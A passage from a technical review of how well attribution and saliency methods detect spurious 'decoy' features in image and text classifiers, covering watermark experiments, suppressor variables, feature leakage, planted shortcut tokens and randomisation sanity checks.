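| Deconvolutional network | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.01 to 1.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 1.04 to 1.20 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 | 1.04 to 1.19 |
| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 | 1.06 to 1.21 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 | 0.97 to 1.15 |
| Edge filter | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.05 |
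| Pixel values | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.98 |

Adding the watermark to a dog photograph raised the RIW for Integrated Gradients by 0.69 in the decoy networks and by 0.60 in the balanced ones. Most of the highlight therefore did not come from the watermark's usefulness for predicting the class. The rise was largest, at 1.11, in the no-watermark networks. Some of that rise may be correct, because the watermark did affect those networks' outputs, but a strong highlight is not evidence that a network learned the watermark in training. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied.

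Clark and colleagues also found that, across all the networks, the presence of the watermark in the photograph explained 45 to 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method. The difference between decoy and balanced training explained only 2 to 3%.

The second figure makes the methods look worse than they are, because the calculation includes unmarked photographs, which add a lot of variation and in which the area is unlikely to stand out for any network. On marked photographs alone, the averages and standard errors in the paper imply that training explains roughly 11% of the variation for Integrated Gradients and 20% for LRP-αβ. Given two marked photographs, one scored with the decoy networks and the other with the balanced networks, the first would then have the higher RIW about 70% of the time for Integrated Gradients and 76% for LRP-αβ, compared with 50% by chance. These figures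 are averages over five networks, and a single network's scores would vary more.

The maps therefore contain some information about reliance, but an auditor could hardly use it. An auditor who measures an RIW of 1.8 on a suspect network has no balanced network to compare it with, and so can't see that a balanced one would give 1.64. The watermark would stand out visually in the maps of both networks.

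### Edge filters and inverted colours

The edge filter in the table is a discrete Laplace filter, which adds up the values of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. The result is zero where the brightness is uniform and large at a sharp edge. The filter does not use any network, yet its RIW of 1.58 on marked dogs is close to the 1.62 to 1.65 that four of the methods gave for the balanced networks. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2024), an earlier benchmark with artificial shapes, similarly found that popular attribution methods often did not significantly outperform edge detectors or random scores at finding the informative pixels.

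The watermark has sharp edges and brightens the picture, and either property could attract the attribution. To separate the two, Clark and colleagues retrained the networks with the colour encoding inverted, so that 0 stood for the lightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and the new decoy networks relied on the watermark about as much as before, with an AUC of 0.92 on similar data and 0.78 on balanced data.

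Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less attribution with the watermark than without it in all three groups. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal for the decoy and balanced networks. The deconvolutional network and LRP-αβ still gave the area more attribution with the watermark, as the edge filter did.

The formulas suggest that this happens because Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero, multiplies the averaged gradient by the pixel's value, and LRP-ε does much the same. A pale watermark has high values in the usual encoding and low values in the inverted one. The arbitrary choice of encoding can therefore determine whether these methods highlight the watermark, even in a network that relies on it.

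The second experiment used the lightness of the whole picture as the decoy. Clark and colleagues encoded 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles as hue, lightness and saturation. For the decoy networks, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. For the balanced networks, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The decoy networks' AUC fell from 0.97 on data like their training data to 0.64 on balanced data, showing that they relied heavily on lightness.

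A good method should have given the lightness channel more attribution in the decoy networks, for both dark and bright pictures. Four of the five methods instead gave it more attribution in bright pictures and less in dark ones, however the network had been trained. The fifth, the deconvolutional network, gave the channel slightly more attribution for both kinds of picture in the decoy networks and showed no such difference in the others. This is the right pattern, but the same method had failed to separate the networks by their watermarks.

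### How far the results extend

The decoy networks relied only partly on the watermark, because a fifth of the dogs had none and a fifth of the cats had one. With a class-wide decoy, a network may ignore the animal completely, and the decoy might then stand out more. Hinns and Martens's zebra network ignored the animal when every zebra had a watermark. But the hand X-ray study found similar false alarms with class-wide decoys that the decoy models relied on heavily, so partial reliance probably does not fully explain them.

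Taking absolute values may also hide a difference between the networks. Suppose half of the watermark's pixels have an attribution of +1 and the other half −1. Their total is zero, so the watermark as a whole has no effect on the score, but the sum of the absolute values is as large as if every pixel had +1. The balanced network might have such a mixture while the decoy network has mostly positive values for "dog". Clark and colleagues did not compare the signed totals or report how much the watermark changed each network's output on individual photographs. The latter would show whether the highlight was stronger in photographs where the watermark changed the output more.

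The choice of methods also matters, because most of those in the study multiply by pixel values in some way, which Yang and Kim had already identified as a likely cause of false alarms. The watermark study did not include Grad-CAM or the plain gradient, the two methods that raised the fewest false alarms in Yang and Kim's test with pasted dogs. It also did not include LIME or the version of SHAP that hides patches of the image, both of which did well on chest X-rays. These two run the model with parts of the image replaced, so they should give little attribution to a patch if replacing it leaves the output unchanged. They could still raise false alarms if the replacement disturbs the model, as the unfamiliar watermark disturbed the no-watermark networks.

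Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they used only small convolutional networks and each method's default settings, and that they could not control how much information the animals themselves carried. No published reply to the study seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Repeating the experiment with a class-wide decoy and methods that hide patches would be useful.

### The horse tag again

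The study was a response to the famous copyright tag on the horse photographs. In that case, a map highlights the tag, the tag turns out to be more common in one class, and people conclude that the model relies on it. Clark and colleagues object to this reasoning, and their no-watermark networks show how it can fail. On test data with the watermark on 80% of the dogs, these networks' maps would highlight the watermark, and a check of the data would show that it was associated with dogs. But the networks had never learned that association, and the watermark made them worse at recognising dogs.

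A highlight is evidence of reliance only if it is more likely for a decoy model than for a clean one:

odds after seeing the highlight = odds before × P(highlight | decoy model) / P(highlight | clean model).

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model relies on a tag, and that the method would highlight the tag in 95% of decoy models and 90% of clean ones. Seeing the highlight should raise the auditor's estimate only to 21%. If the method highlighted the tag in 10% of clean models instead, the estimate should rise to 70%.

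The conclusion about the horse classifier still holds, because Lapuschkin and colleagues also removed the tag and added it to another picture. Their comparison with a deep network is also some evidence that salience doesn't fully explain why the maps highlight the tag. The tag was just as conspicuous in the deep network's input, but that network's average map for horses was concentrated near the centre of the picture. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), an earlier comparison of the same two types of model, also found that the deep network's maps highlighted the object, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted its surroundings.

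However, the horse maps may differ partly because they were made with different LRP rules. Clark and colleagues found that, with inverted colours, results for LRP-ε and LRP-αβ moved in opposite directions on the same photographs and networks. They did not test a Fisher vector classifier, so their results don't settle whether the choice of rule affected the horse maps.

### Features that cancel noise

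Even a method that describes the model's calculation correctly can give attribution to a feature that does not predict the label. A suppressor is a feature that carries no information about the label on its own but helps a model remove noise from another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use an example with two features. Let the label y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let d be a disturbance that has nothing to do with the label and averages zero. The features are

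x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d.

The model f(x) = x₁ − x₂ recovers the label perfectly. Here x₁ could represent the brightness of fur under a translucent watermark, and x₂ the brightness of the watermark over plain background. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ leaves the brightness of the fur.

For a dog with d = 3, the input is (4, 3), the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, −1). Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) and marginal SHAP all give (4, −3). The suppressor x₂ gets three sevenths of the total absolute attribution, although someone who knew only x₂ could do no better than chance at telling cats from dogs.

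A paired-input test shows that the model's output does not depend on the watermark. Removing the watermark makes d zero in both features, so the input becomes (1, 0) and the output is still 1. The map nevertheless highlights the watermark whenever there is one. An auditor who stopped the model from using x₂ would make it less accurate on marked pictures.

Wilming and colleagues extend the example to features with correlated random noise. If the noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best linear model has weights in the ratio

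w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂.

With the values from one of the paper's illustrations (c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5), the ratio is −1.01, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative feature's. The paper proves that the gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients, and marginal and conditional SHAP all attribute importance to the suppressor. The common quality check that deletes high-scoring features does the same, so methods score better on it when they highlight suppressors.

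*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that a method should attribute importance to a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. The paper calls this the statistical association property. One of its examples is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model may use age to interpret the reading. A doctor who saw age highlighted might wrongly conclude that the disease was more common at some ages than at others.

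The sign of a suppressor's score can also mislead people. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes patients who eat breakfast before a diabetes test. Apart from random noise, their blood glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes. After an average breakfast of 60 units, a reading of 129 is halfway between the expected values for a healthy patient (109) and a diabetic one (149). After a breakfast of 110 units, 129 is the expected value for a healthy patient. For a given reading, a large breakfast is therefore evidence against diabetes, and Shapley values give it a negative score, which people could misread as meaning that large breakfasts help prevent the disease.

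Whether this is an error depends on what the explanation is for. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that some applications need explanations of what the model computes, while others need explanations of how the data are related. The model x₁ − x₂ depends on x₂ in the first sense, because changing x₂ alone changes the output. Sarpong and Commey recommend the first kind of explanation for debugging, but an auditor who uses it can't assume that every feature in the calculation is itself associated with the label.

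#### A remedy that fails for class-wide decoys

The Pattern method scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which avoids crediting suppressors. In the example, the output equals y, which has covariance 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂, so the suppressor scores zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) adapts the idea to more complex models. Its method, PatternLocal, starts with a simple approximation of the model, such as LIME's, then measures how each feature varies with the approximation's output in similar training examples. PatternLocal gave fewer false positives than the established methods on images with suppressors.

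These methods would be a poor choice for detecting a class-wide decoy. In the earlier two-feature example, the covariance of each feature with the output is ¼ for both Model A and Model B, so Pattern gives the same result for the decoy model and the clean one. Pattern removes false alarms about features unrelated to the label, but a class-wide decoy is perfectly related to the label whether or not the model uses it.

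Another weakness of scoring features one at a time by their association with the label is that it misses features that matter only in combination, as Martin and Haufe point out. If two independent features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is their product, neither predicts the label alone. Their own solution handles combinations but requires knowing which features cause which, and an auditor looking for an unknown decoy is unlikely to know that.

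Suppression probably does not explain much of the watermark result. If it did, the watermark should receive more attribution in the balanced networks, which could learn to subtract it, than in the no-watermark networks, which could not. Every method gave it less attribution in the balanced networks.

### Highlights where the signal could have been

Gradients can also highlight an irrelevant part of an image because the same location matters in other images. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) call this feature leakage in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* Each image in their BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, always contains the same square with lines across it. The digit is at the top in a random half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

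The networks were 99.99% accurate, and blacking out the null block almost never changed their predictions, so by this paired-input test they did not rely on it. Their gradient maps still highlighted both the digit and the null block.

Shah and colleagues then made a version with the digit always at the top. The null block looked the same, but the gradient maps now highlighted only the digit. So the lines in the null block can't have been enough to attract the attribution, and it mattered that the digit could have appeared there in the earlier version.

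A small example shows how this happens. Suppose an input has ten positions. One of the first five, chosen at random, contains the label (+1 or −1), and all the others contain 0. A model can find the label by adding up the first five positions:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅.

If the label is at position 2, only x₂ contributes to the output, but the derivative is 1 at all five positions. The gradient shows where the model would respond to a signal, whether or not one is there. This model is linear, so its gradient is the same for every input. A network with a hidden layer could in principle have a nonzero gradient only at position 2. But Shah and colleagues proved that, for an idealised network of unlimited width, there is a best-separating solution whose gradients are equally large at all the positions where the signal can occur and zero elsewhere. In their experiments, ordinary networks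 with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

In this example, gradient times input would correct the map because the empty positions contain 0, but it would not help with a null block full of bright lines. Large gradients at bright pixels could also have contributed to the watermark result, though Clark and colleagues did not test this. A cat's ears may appear almost anywhere near the top of a photograph, so a clean network is likely to have sizeable gradients there. Multiplying those gradients by the values of a pale watermark would produce a highlight.

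Leakage should be a smaller problem when the intended feature and the decoy have separate, fixed places, such as the bones and a corner tag in carefully aligned X-rays. It is harder to rule out in ordinary photographs. Using two collections of photographs, Shah and colleagues ranked the pixels by the size of their gradients and trained new networks on images showing only some of them. When less than 40% of the pixels were shown, the lowest-ranked pixels were more useful for classification than the highest-ranked ones.

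Gradients were much more accurate for networks with adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. They highlighted the digit and not the null block, wherever the digit was. An auditor can't check a suspect network by retraining it this way, because the retrained network might not rely on the same spurious feature.

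## Shortcut words in text classifiers

Networks receive text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and attribution methods can score each token much as they score each pixel of an image. When the decoy is a word, researchers can insert or remove it cleanly and know exactly which tokens it occupies. But a decoy word can be harder to recognise than a hospital tag, because a word like "movie" looks natural in a film review.

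Text also complicates the gradient methods. A network represents each token as an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers, so each token has several hundred derivatives. Some researchers combine these into one score by averaging them, and others use the length of the vector of derivatives (its L2 norm). For two derivatives, 3 and −4, the average is −0.5 and the length is 5. Averaging lets large positive and negative values cancel out, so the choice of score can affect whether a method detects a decoy.

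### Inserting tokens that decide the label

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) propose a protocol for testing attribution methods on text.

1. Choose a type of decoy, such as a single token whose presence decides the label.
2. Copy some examples from a real dataset, insert the decoy, and set each label to match the decoy, whatever the text says. Add these examples to the original data. Also make a synthetic test set in which every example has the decoy.
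3. Train one classifier on the original data and another of the same design on the mixed data. Both should do about equally well on the ordinary test set.
4. Run both on the synthetic test set. The classifier trained on mixed data should be almost 100% accurate, and the other should do no better than chance.
5. Use each attribution method to rank the tokens in the synthetic test examples.
6. Check whether the decoy tokens come first.

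The fourth step shows that the classifier predicts the decoy's class even when the rest of the text indicates a different one. A classifier like Model C, for which either feature is sufficient, would fail this step. Sarpong and Commey value the protocol because it establishes what the model relies on, which human annotations of important words cannot do.

Bastings and colleagues tested three types of decoy, using tokens that did not occur in the original data:

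- **Single token:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" decide the label only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first decides the label.

The two-token decoys imitate ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which the "3" means nothing without the "10". Film-review classifiers are known to use such ratings as shortcuts. To stop the classifiers from treating any strange token as a signal, the researchers also inserted single tokens from the decoy pairs into some of the original examples without changing the labels.

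They planted each decoy in short film-review sentences (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The added examples made each dataset 20% larger. They trained an LSTM, which reads a text token by token, and BERT, a pretrained network that relates all the tokens to one another. Every network trained on mixed data was at least 99.7% accurate on its synthetic test set, while those trained on the original data scored 50%. On the ordinary test sets, the decoys lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6 percentage points at most.

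### The best method depends on the network

Precision here is the share of the top-ranked tokens that belong to the decoy. The researchers counted only the top token for single-token decoys and the top two for the others. The table averages their results over the three datasets, with settings that generally worked well for each method.

| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
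|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (vector length) | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The length of the gradient was easily the best score for BERT but a poor one for the LSTM. Gradient times input found all the single-token decoys in the LSTM but fewer than half of them in BERT. Someone who chose gradient times input because it worked on the LSTM could therefore have missed most of the single-token decoys in BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

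Methods that found a single token also did not always find a pair. A precision of 0.5 can mean that a method finds one of the two tokens every time but ranks the other low. For the token in context in Wikipedia comments, a reader would have had to go through an average of 26 tokens in the LSTM's gradient ranking to find both. The type of decoy also mattered for images, where SHAP found watermarks but largely missed blurring.

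Small changes in settings had large effects on precision. When the researchers averaged BERT's derivatives instead of taking the length of the gradient vector, precision fell to between 0.34 and 0.46. Integrated Gradients did no better on BERT than gradient times input when the baseline was a vector of zeros. When the baseline was BERT's mask token, the precision of Integrated Gradients on single tokens rose from 0.43 to 0.80.

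These figures measure misses but not false alarms, because Bastings and colleagues did not rank the tokens for the classifiers trained on the original data. A method that ranked any unfamiliar token first would have had perfect precision on the single-token decoys. Gradient times input scored low on BERT, so unfamiliar tokens do not automatically rank first, but the other methods could still have this problem. Each result also comes from a single training run.

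### Articles as decoys

Zhou and colleagues used ordinary words instead of invented tokens. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, as they had done with the bird photographs, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. This made the articles a spurious feature shared by every review in a class, and the only words useful for predicting the label. The networks were over 97% accurate.

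The first test examined attention, a layer in many text networks that gives each word a weight and combines the words accordingly. The weights add up to 1, and people often read them as attributions. In the first network, articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Their average share of attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%. An auditor looking at the weights would have had almost no reason to notice the articles. Their weights were probably this low because the network mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies attention, so it can identify an article from the words around it.

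In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The articles in the other half were randomly set to all "the" or all "a". When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average. Judging by the figures, the uninformative ones received about as much, although each group made up only about 4% of the words. The results also varied greatly between runs of the same experiment.

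Zhou and colleagues then tested rationale models, in which a selector picks some of the words and a classifier receives only those. In the simpler task, all but one of these models picked articles almost perfectly. The remaining model, which had to choose the fewest words, tended to pick the first few words of a review but still included some articles.

In the harder task, the rationale models still picked almost only articles, but some of these were uninformative. The problem was worse for the model whose selector was trained by reinforcement learning, which also missed some informative articles. These false alarms are misleading because the uninformative articles look just like the real decoy. Like Attri-Net, a rationale model can explain only its own answers, not another network's.

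### A decoy made by deletion

Anyone who read the data would notice the tokens "#0" and "#1". Idahl and colleagues wanted decoys that could reveal whether explanations help people, so they required each decoy to be adoptable, meaning that a model will learn it, and natural, meaning that it could occur in real data and does not stand out.

They describe a decoy's strength with three quantities. Applicability is the number of examples that contain the decoy, and coverage is that number as a share of the dataset. Productivity is the share of those examples with their most common label. If 90 of the 100 reviews containing a word are positive, the word's productivity is 0.9. A class-wide decoy has a productivity of 1, and its coverage equals its class's share of the dataset.

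For a model to adopt a decoy, the decoy should be simpler or much more productive than the intended rule, and it should cover enough examples for the model to learn it. The model must also be able to represent the decoy. For example, a model that only counts words cannot learn a decoy that depends on word order.

An earlier decoy met the first condition but not the second. The word "text" was inserted at a random place in positive sentences and "video" in negative ones, which produced phrases like "take text the movie to a higher level". Most readers would suspect the data after a few such sentences.

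The "movie" decoy avoids this problem because Idahl and colleagues made it only by deleting the negative sentences that contained the word. No single sentence looks altered, and a reader would notice the deletions only by counting how often "movie" appears under each label. The word's productivity in the training data became 1, but it was not a class-wide decoy, since most positive sentences do not contain it.

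BERT's accuracy on test sentences containing "movie" was 47.5%, about what one would expect if it classified nearly all of them as positive. However, the effect on its overall accuracy must have been small. Fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contained the word, so even a fall from 100% to 47.5% on those would lower overall accuracy by less than two percentage points. Idahl and colleagues recommend checking for a substantial drop in accuracy on the original data, but this check would have missed both their own decoy and the inserted tokens of Bastings and colleagues. It works only on examples where the label associated with the decoy is wrong, and people can select those only if they already suspect the word.

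### Actors' names in a language model

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names in film reviews as a decoy that is both natural and easy to control. They replaced names so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that is very small by current standards, to classify the reviews.

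Planted names lowered accuracy even when they appeared in very few training reviews. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained them, a paired-input test that put the wrong actor into a test review and left the rest unchanged lowered accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points. When the share was 1%, the four trained models correctly classified only 1 to 7% of negative reviews that named the "positive" actor. With names in 0.1% of reviews, and only 80% of those under the matching label, accuracy still fell by 4 points.

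To test the attribution methods, Eshuijs and colleagues inserted either the "negative" actor's name or a random name of the same gender into 1,000 positive reviews. They measured how well each method's scores separated the actor's name from the random names. The random names are a good control for false alarms because they are just as conspicuous, so a method that highlights every name would do no better than chance. LIME separated the names better than Integrated Gradients.

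Their own method, Head-based Token Attribution, was about as good as LIME at ranking the planted names above the random ones, but left a wider gap between the two sets of scores. A wider gap makes it easier to choose a threshold without knowing the decoy. The method uses the attention heads, the parts of the model that copy information from one token to another. If Aᵢ is the attention that a head pays to token i from the end of the text, and Lᵢ is how strongly the information it would copy favours one label over the other, then

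score of token i = Σ Aᵢ × Lᵢ,

where the sum runs over the heads that most affect the answer. Including Lᵢ matters because, as the beer reviews showed, attention alone can be a poor guide.

Switching off the heads that responded to the names reduced the average accuracy loss from 30 points to 6, and accuracy on the original reviews changed by less than one point. This is strong evidence that much of the decoy's effect depended on these heads.

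In one review, Eshuijs and colleagues' method also gave its highest score to the "10" in "Rating: 4/10", which LIME and Integrated Gradients almost ignored. They count this as a success, but they don't report removing the rating to check whether the classifier relied on it, so the other two methods may have been right to give it little weight. They also warn that their method could highlight a final full stop, because a language model's representation of the full stop can contain information about the whole sentence.

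### Identity words in hate-speech detection

For larger language models, the best evidence comes from shortcut words that occur naturally in the data rather than ones planted by researchers. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied words for race, gender and religion in hate-speech detection. They tested 16 versions of attribution methods on BERT, the similar network RoBERTa, and models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each comment, they swapped the identity word for one naming another group and measured how much the predicted probability changed.

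Within a single model, the attributions helped identify which predictions depended on the identity word. Wang and colleagues took 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions on comments that mentioned race and flagged the half with the longest gradient vectors on that word. Swapping the word changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the rest. A larger language model, asked to judge which predictions were biased, did much worse, with averages of 4.42 points for those it flagged and 2.35 for the others. But the correlation between the gradient flag and the size of the change was only 0.19, so the flag is better for narrowing a search than for judging a single comment. Scores based on averaged derivatives did much worse than those based on vector length, as they had for Bastings and colleagues.

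Comparing models was harder. The researchers ranked ordinary and debiased versions of each model by their average attribution on identity words, then checked the ranking against the effect of swapping those words in new comments. No attribution method consistently ranked the models as well as a direct word-swap test on a separate set of comments. The direct test ranked the language models perfectly, although there were only four versions of each. Wang and colleagues suggest that debiasing changes the attributions, which makes them hard to compare between models. The watermark study found a similar problem in images, where the amount of attribution was a poor indicator of which networks relied on the mark.

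### Searching for words nobody suspects

With text, an auditor can also search the training data for suspicious phrases, then test whether the model uses them. Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), in *DISCO*, automated this with a program that finds phrases that often occur in texts the model assigns to one class. The program then inserts each phrase into other texts that the model classifies with low confidence. If the model still tends to choose the same class, the program reports the phrase.

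The researchers planted phrases such as "ten nine eight seven" in the training data. The program found all of them in MultiRC, a set of questions about short passages. In SST-2, it missed some even when 80% of the examples contained a planted phrase and 90% of those had the same label. A person must also decide which of the reported phrases are spurious. When four developers judged phrases from models trained on unaltered data, they agreed completely for MultiRC, but for one model trained on SST-2 their agreement was no better than chance.

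*UNMASK*, by Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), can find more general patterns. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns as short pieces of code, such as a test for negation. The method keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the meaning, and the method measures how much the classifier's output changes.

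In MNLI, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, BERT used nine of the ten patterns that reached this stage, but RoBERTa used only six. Both had trained on the same data, so a pattern's association with a label does not show that a particular model relies on it. The count of nine may be somewhat too high, because the rewriting often removed several patterns at once, and an effect attributed to one could have come from another. In film reviews, the program found no pattern that the classifier used.

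This procedure is poorly suited to class-wide decoys. One optional filter discards patterns that occur in nearly all examples of a class, on the assumption that they help define the class. Before the rewriting stage, the program also checks how the classifier handles examples that contain the pattern but have a different label, but for a class-wide decoy the training data contain no such examples.

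## What randomisation tests and impossibility theorems show

Randomisation tests check only whether a method's maps depend on what the network has learned, and they take much less work than experiments with planted decoys. If the maps are the same for every network, they cannot distinguish a decoy model from a clean one. But researchers disagree about how to run these tests and what a pass or a fail means. Impossibility theorems concern how much anyone can infer from attributions that do depend on the model.

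### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and made a new map after each step. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

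They ran the first test on Inception, which classifies ImageNet photographs, and both tests on small networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared maps by structural similarity (SSIM), by the directions of their edges (HOG), and by rank correlation, which measures how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels' importance.

| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
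|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changes | The map changes |
| Grad-CAM | The map changes | The map changes and breaks up |
| Guided Backpropagation | The map hardly changes | The map changes but still covers most of the digit |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | The object stays visible, but the signs change | The digit stays visible, but the signs change |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass the randomisation tests, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. The maps from the failing methods looked much like the output of an edge filter.

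The mixed result for Integrated Gradients depends on how one compares the maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, replied to an early version of the study. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero for any network, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. Two maps that share those zeros but have unrelated positive scores elsewhere still have a rank correlation of about 0.98. The correlation fell to about 0.4 when Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, and to zero when they kept the signs.

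So Integrated Gradients does respond to the weights, but people often look at maps of absolute values, in which the digit stays visible whatever the weights are. A white hospital tag on a black background could stay visible for the same reason. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative scores separately.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that several more methods fail, including the deconvolutional network and some versions of LRP. Of the tested methods that modify backpropagation, only DeepLIFT passed. They traced many of the failures to rules that propagate only positive relevance. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit sends 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts at the first output, the shares are (0.6, 0.4) after one layer, (0.52, 0.48) after two and (0.50016,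 0.49984) after five. If it starts at the second output, the shares after five layers are (0.49984, 0.50016), so the map is almost the same whichever output it is meant to explain.

Sixt and colleagues found that, in a real network, LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical for the same photograph. An auditor could not tell from such maps which class a tag supported. LRP-ε avoids the problem in simple ReLU networks, where it reduces to gradient times input, but the commonly used versions of LRP-αβ do not. The horse-tag study used a rule of that kind for its deep network, so erasing the tag gave better evidence that the network ignored it than the maps did.

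### When the right map should stay the same

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a map may correctly stay the same when the network's weights are randomised. If a network reads handwritten digits, its map should highlight the digit, because the image contains nothing else. A random network also responds to the digit, so its map may highlight the digit too. The similarity then comes from the task and is not evidence about the method. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use for the test.

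They therefore designed tasks for which the right map should differ from a random network's map:

- **Half digits:** they deleted the bottom half of about half of the digit images and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete.
- **Digits with shapes:** they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit image. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy.
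- **Pairs of photographs:** they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the photograph from the first of two groups of classes, here the espresso. The network was about 77% accurate.

On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation's maps changed as much as the gradient's did. Both methods highlighted the espresso but not the baboon for the trained network, and both objects for a random network.

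The experiment on digits with shapes is the most relevant to decoys because, like a decoy model and a clean one, its two trained networks saw the same images but used different objects. But Yona and Greenfeld rely on example maps rather than similarity scores. The experiments with pasted dogs and chest X-rays did measure the difference, and Guided Backpropagation hardly distinguished networks that used the decoy from networks that did not. The decoy experiments are therefore a better reason to reject Guided Backpropagation than the 2018 tests, which are a weak one. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that randomisation tests may be too weak to help people choose between methods.

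### Why noise passes

A method can also pass a randomisation test because its maps are noisy. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) proves that random noise gets nearly the best possible score when similarity is measured with SSIM, because unrelated noise has a covariance of about zero. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may just be noise, which the similarity score cannot distinguish from real sensitivity.

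Randomising from the output backwards also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it whatever the upper layers do, so an accurate attribution map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Residual connections, like those in BERT, let signals bypass a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in an image network with such connections, the network's output scores still correlated with the original ones.

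Strong signals in the lower layers also tend to keep their influence. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, then by Binder and colleagues' formula, random weights have at most about a 3% chance of making the weaker group contribute more. This may help explain the false alarms in the watermark study. A bright mark that strongly activates the lower layers could attract attribution even if the trained upper layers don't use it.

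Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation results with an occlusion test, in which they replaced the highest-scoring patches of an image with blurred copies and measured the fall in the network's output. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which reverses their order in the randomisation tests. Occlusion also has faults. It produces unnatural images, and it can mislead when either of two features is enough to produce the output. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the map, not to rank methods.

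Whether a method passes a randomisation test can depend on how the maps are compared. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), after the last three layers of a network were randomised, one method's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals but an SSIM of only about 0.5. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), maps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but their top tenths, which would matter most to someone looking for a decoy, overlapped by only 11%, barely more than the 10% expected by chance.

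### Different results for text

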